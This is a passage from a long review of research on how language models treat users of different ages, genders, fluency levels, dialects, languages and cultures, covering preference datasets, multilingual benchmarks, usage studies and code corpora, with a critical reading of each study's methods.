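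The personal page had to include the user's hobbies, skills and activities, but the request didn't list any. The models made them up rather than leaving blanks, and their choices depended heavily on the user's age and gender. Entezami and Endres examined 120 of the personal pages by hand. The table shows how many of DeepSeek's 15 pages for each group included a given skill or colour.

| Skill or colour | Young men | Older men | Young women | Older women |
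|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodworking | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Knitting or crochet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Web development | 14 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Writing | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Basic computer skills | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Light blue | 14 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Purple | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

GPT-4.1 was a little less extreme. It gave woodworking to 10 of the 15 older men and to nobody else. It stocked clothing in 19 of the young men's online shops and in at most four of any other group's.

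These results matter for personal taste as well as stereotypes. Given the user's age and gender, the model replaced one default with four, and minority tastes within each group disappeared. A 70-year-old man who knits would get a page about woodworking. Low temperatures and reward training can similarly make a majority answer nearly universal, though the experiment doesn't show which process caused the effect here. The effect would probably be smaller for users who listed their own hobbies.

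The code changed too, but not in a consistent direction. GPT-4.1's personal pages had about 77 lines of styling code for older users, compared with 100 for younger ones. DeepSeek's shops averaged more files for older users (5.7) than for younger ones (4.1), and more files in shops for male users (5.5) than for female users (4.3). Entezami and Endres did not test which sites worked better, so these differences don't show that anyone got worse software. Each group also had only five names, and the smaller differences might depend on the particular names used.

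In a second study, 20 people aged 19 to 36 built personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts. Thirteen noticed that the model had tailored something to them, but they mentioned only the text, such as a work history filled in from earlier chats, and not the design or code. Three people never specified a colour, got blue and white, and kept it. Ten participants spent seven minutes sketching their site on paper beforehand, and six of them ended up with several pages. Of the ten who didn't sketch, seven kept the model's first layout, usually a single scrolling page. Users can therefore end up keeping a default even when they are free to change it, but those who decide what they want first seem to do so less often.

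### How well the user writes English

Users can choose whether to mention their age or schooling, but every prompt shows how well they write. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, built a dataset called FABLE to measure how much this affects the replies. They began with about 174,000 real prompts in English and Chinese, all for writing tasks such as editing a text, drafting a message or writing fiction. A language model then translated Chinese prompts into English at set levels of skill, from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent), on five dimensions that teachers use to grade learners' essays:

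- content, or how relevant and well developed the ideas are
- organisation
- vocabulary
- language use, which mostly means grammar
- mechanics, which covers spelling, punctuation, capital letters and formatting

This produced 190,911 English versions. Zhou and colleagues drew 5,000 at random and sent them all to each of 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored each reply from 1 to 5.

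A one-level rise in a fluency dimension raised the reply's score by 0.04 to 0.14 points. Making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21 points, so at the top of the range, one level of fluency raised the score about as much as making the model four to five times larger. Going from level 1 to level 4 on one dimension would add 0.12 to 0.42 points, and gains on several dimensions add up.

Spelling mistakes in the prompt had little effect on the language of the replies, perhaps because post-training examples pair all sorts of requests with carefully written answers. A misspelled word is also usually easy to identify from context. The prompt's vocabulary and organisation did carry over to the reply. Someone who asked in simple words for help with a letter would tend to get a letter in simple words, which is unhelpful if they wanted to sound more fluent than they are.

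But Zhou and colleagues go too far when they conclude that surface mistakes matter less than higher-level qualities. Mechanics, which includes spelling, and content were the two strongest predictors of reply quality. Both probably affect whether the model understands what the user wants. Mechanics also covers punctuation and formatting, which can change a sentence's meaning more than a misspelling does.

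The evidence on grammar is weaker. In a further test, the researchers paired different Chinese prompts with similar meanings and translated them at different levels. Prompts with better content, vocabulary and mechanics still tended to get better replies, but organisation made almost no difference, and prompts with better grammar tended to get slightly worse replies. In fiction, prompts with richer vocabulary also tended to get worse replies.

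On 100 replies, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the average of two people's scores, so its ranking accounted for only about 30% of the variation in theirs. Random mistakes by the judge would make an effect of fluency harder to detect but wouldn't create one. A consistent bias is more worrying, because a judge that favored elaborate vocabulary, for example, would give higher scores to replies to fluent prompts even if people found them no more useful.

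The judge also worked from a good translation of the original Chinese, so a model could answer the request it was given and still lose points if a poor translation had changed that request. This probably happened sometimes, because people rated 100 of the translations 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning. A low score for content is a related problem, because a prompt with thin ideas gives the model less to work with even if its English is good.

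Finally, no learners of English wrote these prompts. A model imitating poor English may make different mistakes from a Chinese speaker, whose mistakes also differ from those of Spanish or Arabic speakers. The study is good evidence that clearer prompts get better replies from open models, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much worse the replies are for real non-native speakers.

### Dialect

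Haq and Saldías compared the effects of stating an identity and writing in a dialect. They asked models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics, and rewrote the instruction in AAL or in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. Refusals fell almost to zero when the instruction was in dialect, although they had risen when the user claimed to be Black. Replies to dialect instructions were also more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion. These models' safety training may make them respond more to the names of groups than to how their members write. The dialect instructions also asked for "help", which the plain one did not, and this might explain some of the difference.

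Dialect can also affect a model earlier, while it is learning which replies people prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They used grammar and spelling rules to convert the prompts and replies from White Mainstream English into African American Language. A reward model is correct if it gives the better reply the higher score.

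All 17 reward models were less accurate in AAL, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the request was in WME, but scored a reply that gave a number higher when the user asked in AAL, "What my partner iPhone PIN?" A model trained with such rewards could learn to be less careful with AAL speakers.

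Mire and colleagues also compared the scores for the same reply in both varieties. All 17 reward models scored the WME version higher, usually by a moderate to large margin. This held even when the prompt was in AAL, so training on these scores would push a model to answer AAL prompts in WME. Only AAL speakers can say whether they would mind. The researchers suggest that the lower accuracy may be partly due to a shortage of AAL in preference data, which would add to its scarcity in web corpora.

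The result changed when people had written the text. On 2,365 tweets and other AAL texts paired with human translations into WME, six reward models favoured WME, nine favoured AAL, and two showed no clear preference, though many of the differences were very small. The rule-based AAL may have scored badly because it looked odd. In earlier tests, AAL speakers rated the naturalness of text altered by the spelling rules at about 3 out of 5, and in one converted reply "upload" became "uploat". But the human-written texts are a poor test too, since they came without prompts and most were social media posts rather than answers. The drop in accuracy is fairly convincing, but whether the models have a general bias against AAL will remain uncertain until someone tests them on replies that AAL speakers wrote.

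### The same questions in other languages

The gap between languages on exam questions has become small for the leading models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists results for models including Claude Fable 5.2 on Global-MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, as percentages of each model's own score in English. An October 2025 version of the page has similar figures for earlier models.

| Language | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
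|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.6% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Arabic | 84.7% | 96.6% | 96.9% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Bengali | 72.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 64.7% | 94.0% | 89.5% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 46.1% | 87.0% | 78.9% | 96.3% | 98.5% |

The later models were tested with a different translation and the highest reasoning setting, which may explain some of the improvement, but hardly all of it. The remaining gap depends on the model. Fable 5.2's Yoruba score is 1.5% below its English score, while the gap is 13% for Haiku 5.5, the smallest current model in the table.

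*HealMed* (2026) found a similar divide in medicine. It has 1,000 examples in nine languages, and two medical experts checked every translation. On the questions with fixed answers, five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six more widely written languages. For the other nine models, which were open or specialised in medicine, the gap reached 26.8 points. Average accuracy across all 14 models was 15.4 points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu.

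A simple gap can be misleading when models differ in general ability. On one test, the tiny Gemma-3-1B had a gap of 2.7 points between English and other languages, while the 27-billion-parameter version had a gap of 6.4. The small model wasn't better at languages, since it did badly in English too and had little to lose. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, therefore asked each question ten times per language and fitted the line

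success rate in other languages = m × success rate in the source language

The source language is usually English. If m is 0.93, a model that gets a question right 80% of the time in English should get it right about 74% of the time in another language. By this measure, the 27-billion-parameter model was clearly better, with an m of 0.77 against 0.58.

Across 20 models, the median m rose from 0.90 in older models to 0.97 in newer ones on school mathematics, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on a harder exam. Some of the rise could come from test questions leaking into training data. A third test showed no such trend. It uses facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, and models can't search the web during it. Models seem to have become much better at reasoning in any language, but they still often fail to produce a fact in one language that they can produce in another. This can also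 affect English speakers who ask about something that only Korean sources cover.

Choosing an answer is also easier than writing one. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested whether text survives translation through a series of languages and back. Gemini-3-Flash scored 91.0 on the most widely written languages and 75.4 on African and South American languages, where the next best model scored only 43.7. Errors build up over several translations, so a single reply would lose less than these scores suggest.

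The gap is larger when models act as agents that use email, calendars and other tools to carry out tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents in English and ten other languages, none of them rare. With three attempts per task, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 82.7% of the time in English and 73.6% in the other languages. GPT-5.4 fell from 68.4% to 58.5%, and the largest gap for any agent was 18.4 points. Claude's gap was 14 points with a single attempt, because in the other languages it often found the solution eventually but less reliably. Within one model family, larger models did better in every language but had wider gaps.

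### How much of the gap comes from the corpus

Translation and grading errors caused part of the agents' gap. Caciolai and colleagues attributed 55% of Claude's extra failures to the model, 35% to mistakes in translating the tasks, and 10% to the automatic grader. If the same proportions apply to the 14-point gap, the model accounts for about 8 points. One task was to find calendar events whose titles began with a certain word. In Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, the translation turned "titles" into job titles, and the agent failed every time. In *HealMed*, correcting the machine translations changed accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu by an average of 4 to 6 points, up or down, depending on the language. That is about as large as the whole gap for the best models.

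The remaining gap does not simply follow the amount of text in each language. German, Japanese and Chinese have almost equal shares of Common Crawl's pages, but in *HealMed*, accuracy fell by no more than 3.8 points from English to German, by 6.1 to Japanese and by 6.5 to Chinese. The agents also lost the most in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. German shares an alphabet and many words with English, which may help a model apply what it learned from English text. Thai, which is much less common online than Chinese, lost only 5.9 points.

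Scarcity of training data probably still matters, because Swahili and Zulu lost the most even though they use the same alphabet as English. But a paired experiment cannot show whether the cause is too few web pages, too little preference data, or a tokenizer that splits Zulu words badly. Only retraining with different data can do that. A developer deciding whether to collect more text or recruit more raters needs to know the cause, though a user choosing a model may not.

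### Requests that real users would make

Keeping the request the same makes the comparison fair, but it also removes some of the ways users differ. An exam question translated from English into Yoruba tests whether a model can reason in Yoruba, but not whether it can answer what people in Ibadan want to ask, such as which documents a local school requires. A model could do equally well on the translated questions and the English originals and still be much less useful to people in Ibadan.

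FABLE measures only the first reply, but real users who get a poor one may rephrase the request, switch to English or give up. Rephrasing would take time but lead to a better result than the experiment suggests, and giving up would lead to a worse one. People who know the least English have the fewest ways to recover from a poor reply, so a small gap in first replies could grow over a conversation.

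## Studies of what people prefer and how models serve them

Most of the experiments so far compared models' answers with an answer key, survey results or another model's judgment. These comparisons can't show whether a reply suits the person who asked, so some researchers have shown people several replies and recorded their choices, or asked people to describe the AI they want. Others have studied how people use existing models.

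### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares the replies that people choose with the replies that models write. The Meta study is also known by the name of its dataset, Community Alignment. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matching each sample to the country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as how to overcome stage fright or what electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece. For each request, they picked one of four short replies.

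Seventy percent of the requests tested one of two value dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, equality and a say in decisions. For example, if someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, a traditional reply might suggest they turn to their faith for support, while a secular one might remind them that healing takes time.

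Two of the four replies represented opposite ends of a dimension, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default output of Llama 3.3, one of Meta's models. To get the first three, the researchers asked Llama for different perspectives and chose the clearest examples by hand. They counted a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0, then averaged these values. Someone who chose three secular-rational replies, two balanced ones and one traditional one would score (3 + 1 + 0) / 6, or about 0.67.

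People's scores centred on the balanced reply but spread widely in all five countries. Scores differed little between countries, although the same two dimensions separate the countries clearly in the World Values Survey. That survey asks about God, abortion and national pride, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that requests for travel tips and wedding toasts bring out national differences less. For requests like these, a developer could have predicted little about which reply a user would choose from the user's country alone.

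The researchers then sent the same requests to 21 models, including older versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. GPT-4o judged whether each reply leaned further towards one end than the balanced reply did. It was right 80–91% of the time on replies the researchers had labelled by hand. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side, and they matched only 41% of people's scores.

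The pattern was weaker in other languages. Models still leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but their scores were more scattered. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. When Zhang and colleagues asked a small Llama model to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, the English version praised civic engagement and inclusivity, while the Hindi version stressed free access, neutrality and saving time.

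### How to read the 41%

The 41% is the share of people who, on both dimensions, scored at least as high as that dimension's lowest-scoring model. It is easy to misread as the share of people whom the models satisfied, but someone just below that minimum on one dimension counted as unmatched even if they would have been happy with most of the models' replies.

The main analysis also excludes every case in which people chose Llama's default reply. They chose it 61% of the time in the United States, where one might expect an American model to do best, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random. The researchers left it out because it usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave people two options at one end of the scale and one at the other. When they put it back, people's scores shifted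 towards self-expression, but a sizable group in every country still leaned towards survival values, and the balance between traditional and secular-rational choices stayed about the same.

Some of the spread among people may be due to chance. Each person saw about 14 requests on the two dimensions, and an American would have about three choices left on each dimension after the default choices are removed. If everyone picked at random from the three labelled replies, about 40% of people would still score at or above the midpoint, roughly where the models' scores began, on both dimensions. Each model's score averaged many more replies, so the models would look more tightly clustered than people even if the models' underlying scores varied just as much.

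But chance cannot explain why 21 models from different companies lean the same way. Reply length might explain a little of it, because people chose between replies of two or three sentences, while the models could write longer ones with more room to mention inclusivity. The study is strong evidence that the models shared a default, but the 41% figure is a poor estimate of how many people that default serves badly.

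### Why similar candidates hide a taste

A shared default also affects preference data, because raters can usually choose only between replies that models have written. If a religious person who has lost a parent sees four secular replies, they will pick the one with the best wording. The data will then show that they preferred that wording, but not that they wanted a prayer.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. When models wrote four replies independently, an average of only 15% of the sets contained a traditional reply, and 30% contained a survival one. If each reply has the same probability p of being traditional, the chance of getting at least one in a set of four is

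1 − (1 − p)^4

For this to equal 15%, p must be about 4%. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because choosing words more randomly need not change the values they express.

If 40% of raters would choose a traditional reply whenever they saw one, and 150 of 1,000 sets contained such a reply, raters would choose it 60 times. Traditional replies would then make up 6% of the examples for a model trained only on the chosen replies. A reward model would do better in principle, because it compares the chosen reply with the rejected ones and could learn that traditional replies are chosen 40% of the time when they appear. But it would have only 150 sets to learn this from, and none for many kinds of request.

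The majority's taste is also hard to learn from such data. If all four replies are secular, a rater's choice among them does not show that secular people like secular replies. The reward formulas describe how training can shrink a taste that raters express, but here the taste is lost before training because raters have no way to express it.

### Asking for different candidates

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose making the replies in a set deliberately unlike one another. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. In practice, they asked one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any of the values in the study. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival reply from 30% to 53%. In the example above, raters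 would choose a traditional reply 240 times in 1,000 instead of 60.

To see whether training could use the extra variety, the researchers took the opening prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, and prepared three sets of replies: one that a single Llama model wrote independently of each other, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and one that the Llama model wrote to be deliberately different. GPT-4o then simulated a rater who always wanted one value, such as tradition. The researchers used its choices to adapt two Llama models by four methods, ranging from showing the model ten examples to reinforcement learning.

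Asking one model for deliberately different replies was much more useful than collecting replies from more models. Models adapted with independently written replies, even those from 21 models, expressed the desired value barely more than the originals did. When the replies were deliberately different, the models whose parameters the researchers had adjusted beat the originals in about 70–90% of comparisons. This held for all four values, including those the models already favoured.

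GPT-4o both chose the training replies and judged the results, and it was right about 86% of the time on one dimension and 78% on the other. Using the same judge makes the comparison between datasets fair, but a real person with traditional values would be less consistent and would also care about other things. The experiment shows that a model can learn a taste when the candidate replies differ, but not whether people with that taste would like the adapted model.

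The researchers used the method to collect a new dataset from real people. In the first turn of each conversation, raters saw three deliberately different replies and one default reply. The table compares the dataset with PRISM and with HH, an older collection from Anthropic.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
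| People who chose | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Typical conversations per person | Unknown | 6 | 26 |

At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same prompt. Raters also explained 44% of their choices, giving reasons that the choices alone would not have shown. One rater preferred a reply because it recognised that each child develops at their own pace.

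### Missing from the model or only from its default

The jump from 15% to 60% bears on a wider dispute about whether a taste is missing from a model's output because the model never learned it or because the model learned it but seldom uses it. Developers need more text from people who hold the taste if the model hasn't learned it, but better instructions or preference data might be enough if it has.

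Zhang and colleagues argue that the values they studied are missing only from models' default replies, and their evidence is fairly strong. Models expressed values that seldom appeared otherwise when given a one-sentence request, and some expressed them in Hindi without such a request. Llama also wrote the traditional and survival replies in the survey, which thousands of people chose over its default reply. The researchers picked those replies by hand, but only from replies the model had written.

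The evidence that models lack some knowledge altogether comes from more specific facts. OLMo-7B had not memorised any clothing for 65 of 110 cultures, and models answered questions about rare facts badly until researchers supplied the relevant text. If asked for variety, such a model would be more likely to guess than to name a Yemeni garment correctly. Even with the request for diverse values, 40% of the sets had no traditional reply, though for some requests it may be hard to say what a traditional reply would be.

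Both sides can be right about different tastes. Respect for parents and trust in God appear throughout a large web corpus, so a model can learn them even if its default replies rarely express them. The way a particular community consoles a widow may appear on a handful of pages or none. Other tastes may fall between these cases, because cultural content is scarcer in post-training data than on web pages, and a model may get little training in using what it learned earlier. The best test is to ask the model for a reply that reflects the taste and have people who hold that taste judge it. GPT-4o can recognise that a reply mentions faith, but a believer might still find the reply hollow.

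If a model can cater to a taste but doesn't do so by default, users have to know that another kind of reply is possible and ask for it. People who seldom see their tastes in a model's output may be the least likely to ask.

### What people ask for in their own words

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, was an earlier attempt to find out what individuals want from models. Older preference datasets had mostly pooled the choices of a few paid raters, whereas PRISM records who made each choice and includes samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, but all spoke English and did paid online work, and few lived in poorer countries.

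Participants also wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary AI how to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. The table shows how many people wanted or rejected some of the values.

| Value | Wanted | Mixed | Rejected |
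|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Kindness and support | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Behaving like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Limits on harmful content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Trying to influence users | 12 | 5 | 265 |

The low percentages make people seem to disagree more than they do. The answers averaged only 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. Someone who did not mention politeness probably did not want a rude chatbot, and people may leave out whatever models already do well. Only a few values, such as human-like behaviour, divided the people who brought them up. Some wanted to feel they were talking to a real person, while others found this creepy or feared that AI would replace human relationships.

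People can also agree on a word but disagree about its meaning. Some of those who asked for truth wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted views that most people dislike. These wishes would conflict in a reply about a disputed medical treatment. Many people also attached conditions, such as no abusive language unless the user asks for it. A record of which of two replies someone preferred would not capture such conditions.

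Preferences differed modestly between demographic groups. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for kindness and support. If half the participants were men, about 17% of men and 29% of everyone else would have asked for these, and gender would account for only about 2% of the variation. People with graduate degrees were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and about 11 points less likely to ask for politeness.

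Some regional gaps were larger. People from Nordic countries were 19 points more likely than those in the comparison group to ask for customisation, and people from German-speaking Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for careful, critical thinking. But these groups were smaller, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the analysis as exploratory. They used the same answers to choose which traits to test and to run the tests, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.

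The remaining variation partly reflects personal taste, but also what a person happened to think of that day and how the researchers read the answer. Two people who sorted the same sample agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49. Separating lasting tastes from passing thoughts would require asking the same people again. The safest reading is that gender, education and region only weakly predict what one person wants, which fits the wide spread within each country in Community Alignment. The categories also leave out requests for brevity or a particular style of language, so the study provides little evidence about many of the tastes that people notice most in a reply.

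People do not always choose what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 replies that made factual claims, and 9 of those replies had at least one error. In two conversations, the user picked the reply with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny and the models are old, but the result shows how preference data could reward fluent but false replies even when raters care about truth. One user, who asked whether Covid vaccines were safe, dismissed correct replies as propaganda.

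### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

Chatbot users can ask for a different response, but autocomplete, which suggests the next few words as someone types, usually gives writers no way to describe their background or tastes. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested how autocomplete affects writers from different cultures. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online and randomly assigned them to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o.

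Each person wrote at least 50 words in English on four subjects: a favourite food, a favourite celebrity, a favourite festival, and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. When the writer paused, a suggestion appeared in grey, and they could accept it with one key or keep typing. After accepting one, they had to type at least one character before seeing another, so they couldn't fill the page by pressing the same key.

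The suggestions made both groups more productive, but the Americans gained more. The suggestions also made the Indians' writing more like the Americans' in both subject matter and style. Indian writers using the assistant shifted towards Western foods, for example, and tended to describe their own food and festivals as if explaining them to a Western outsider. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this process with a writer who intends to name the Indian actor Shah Rukh Khan, sees Sylvester Stallone suggested, and accepts it to save effort.

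The researchers assigned the assistant at random, so the change in the Indians' writing is good evidence that the assistant affected it. The researchers attribute the difference in productivity to cultural distance between the model and the Indian writers, but most Indians do not speak English as a first language, so fluency could also have affected how much the suggestions helped. Studying Indian writers who grew up speaking English would help separate the two explanations.

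The experiment measured how the texts changed but not whether the writers minded. An Indian asking an American manager for leave may be glad of an American-sounding email, but few people would want a description of their own festival to sound as if a tourist had written it. If people publish such descriptions, future corpora could include them as examples of how Indians write, and a coverage ratio based on authorship would not show the loss.

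### Dialect in text and in speech

Developers may try to serve a group better by making models imitate how its members talk. *Rejected Dialects* found that reward models favoured replies in White Mainstream English (WME) even when the prompt was in African American Language (AAL), but it did not establish what AAL speakers would prefer. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) asked AAL speakers what they preferred.

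The researchers took 100 written dialogues in which a chatbot might plausibly take part, such as those between a patient and a doctor or a customer and a shop. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama rewrote the chatbot's side in AAL at three strengths, and a control version used WME. AAL speakers then rated the chatbots on qualities such as warmth, trustworthiness and suitability for the role, and on whether they would want to use them.

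The AAL chatbots often did worse than the WME one in text, but not in speech. The researchers turned the best set of replies into audio, using a synthetic voice based on an African American speaker. Listeners favoured that voice with light use of AAL over a standard American voice.

The quality of the imitation may explain part of the difference. At the highest strength, the models made more than three changes per turn to suggest pronunciation, such as writing "han'" for "hand". Such spellings can look like mockery, whereas a voice can convey an accent without them. Deas and colleagues also found that many of the AAL texts in C4 did not seem to come from native speakers. The raters were also judging other people's conversations, and might react differently to a chatbot that answered their own questions.

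So the study does not show that African Americans want WME from a chatbot, and it gives even less support for the idea that they want AAL. By an older estimate that Finch and colleagues cite, about 80% of African Americans speak AAL, so many do not. Those who do may want it in a friendly conversation but not in a letter from a clinic. A model can understand AAL and give its speakers accurate, careful answers without copying their grammar, and nothing in the study suggests that they would accept answers that are less accurate or careful.

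### When people prefer the wrong treatment

Following a group's preferences can also do harm. In India, doctors often prescribe antibiotics for viral infections, which antibiotics can't treat, and many patients have come to expect them. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot's advice contradicts what these patients are used to.

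Researchers showed 100 people on a large campus in Bangalore pairs of invented chatbot conversations about a cold, a child's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Participants ranged from security guards and kitchen staff to engineers. Both chatbots in a pair gave the same correct diagnosis. One followed medical guidelines, recommending rest and fluids for the cold. The other followed local habit and prescribed antibiotics. Participants said which advice they would accept.

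Overall, 54% mostly preferred the advice that followed local habit, which is too close to an even split to establish a majority. The difference by education was much clearer: 72% of people who had not gone beyond the twelfth grade preferred that advice, compared with 36% of those with a degree. Many felt that advice to rest was not treatment. One called the guideline chatbot "too passive", and another thought it seemed like a scam.

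The researchers then showed another 100 people a version of the guideline advice with a short explanation. For the cold, the explanation was that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and a cold isn't bacterial. Of this group, 85% mostly preferred the guideline advice. The gap between education groups remained, but both shifted toward the guideline advice.

One treatment is safer than the other, so these choices are not purely subjective preferences. A reward model trained on the first group's choices might well learn to favour unnecessary drugs, and a version personalised for less educated users would probably favour them more strongly. But only repeating the guidelines would also serve these users badly if they ignored the advice and went to a pharmacy. The explanation let the chatbot respect what people expected without recommending unnecessary drugs.

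The effect on real patients could be smaller. Participants read finished conversations with a researcher standing by, and nobody was ill or had to lose a day's wages. One participant pointed out that it is hard to weigh facts when you are in pain. The study also took place on a single urban campus, and people in villages, where unnecessary injections are more common, might need more than one sentence to change their minds.

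### Real use in four countries

People's chat histories show which requests a model would have to handle well to serve them. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations, dated December 2022 to February 2026, from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who were paid to donate their full histories. Language models sorted the conversations by purpose and grouped them by topic.

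| Country | Users | Personal use | Some prominent topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 557 | 61.5% | Health (8.0%), earning money online (5.7%) |
| Nigeria | 243 | 55.0% | Current affairs (7.0%), religion |
| Brazil | 246 | 63.7% | Health (9.2%), self-reflection (5.5%) |
| Pakistan | 206 | 55.4% | Translation between Urdu and English (7.2%), earning money online (5.9%) |

Work and coursework each made up about a fifth of the total, so a test based on office tasks or exam questions would miss most of what these people do. Standard categories can also obscure these uses. For example, OpenAI's list of topics groups questions about symptoms with those about religious practice under practical guidance, although answering each well requires quite different knowledge.

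People also increasingly told the model about themselves. By the end of the period, users mainly shared feelings, statements or reflections in roughly a fifth of conversations in each country. Among long-term users, the share rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. One of the researchers read 400 such conversations and found that nearly all of them also contained a request. One user in India described a long-distance relationship and then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable there. A model trained only on American attitudes could give this user a fluent but unhelpful answer.

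In India, users wrote in English in 88.6% of the conversations where they gave the model a task, but in 68.7% of the more personal ones. Most of the difference arose because people raise different subjects in different languages. An English-language test of task performance would still tend to miss the conversations where local norms and personal tastes matter most.

Differences between men and women were mostly too uncertain to rely on. Indian women used ChatGPT for coursework more than Indian men did (26% against 18%), the only gender difference in what people used it for that remained after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. As in PRISM, a demographic label gave little information about an individual.

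The sample is not typical of the four countries. Participants did paid online work, two-thirds were men, and the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. People who tried ChatGPT in Yoruba, got poor answers and gave up would be unlikely to appear in the sample. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella emphasise that they observed what people asked, not whether the answers were accurate or helped. People might use ChatGPT heavily for health questions because its advice is good, or because a doctor is too far away or too expensive.

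Satisfaction surveys come closer to measuring usefulness, but they tend to compare products instead of users. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 people, mostly from online technology communities, and found no reliable difference in satisfaction between Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who came to it from a competitor, so ratings partly reflect habit. More than 80% of respondents used at least two products. Switching between products helps someone whose taste one model doesn't suit, but much less if all the models share a default.

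There is therefore very little direct evidence on whether deployed models are more useful to some groups than to others. None of these studies tracked the requests that members of different groups made for themselves and checked what happened afterwards, such as whether the medicine was right, the letter got a reply or the student passed. Such a study would also have to include people who stopped using the model, and ask those who stayed whether they got what they wanted or just settled for what it offered.

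## Programming languages, libraries and visual taste in generated code

A model's code is easier to judge than its advice, because a computer can run the code and check the result. But code that works can still be wrong for the person who asked for it. A programmer can write the same program in many languages and build it from different libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. Two web pages that do the same job can look nothing alike. Some of these choices have better and worse answers, while others are matters of taste.

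### What goes into a code corpus

Open datasets of code come mostly from GitHub, a website where programmers store projects in folders called repositories. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, released in 2026, contains 224 million public repositories as they stood in August 2025, with files in 770 programming and markup languages. The filtered version for training keeps 173 million repositories, 713 languages and about 4.9 trillion tokens, nearly nine times as many as the previous edition.

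The filtering follows steps that *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes as common to existing code corpora. One program identifies each file's language, and others remove near-copies, personal details and files whose licences restrict reuse. Each step can exclude a larger share of some languages than of others. The full snapshot lists 43.9 billion files. The corpus leaves out the contents of 14.8 billion of them because the program could read the text but not identify a programming language. Many of these are data files, but some are in specialised formats that the program doesn't support. Permissive licences are also rarer in some languages than in others.

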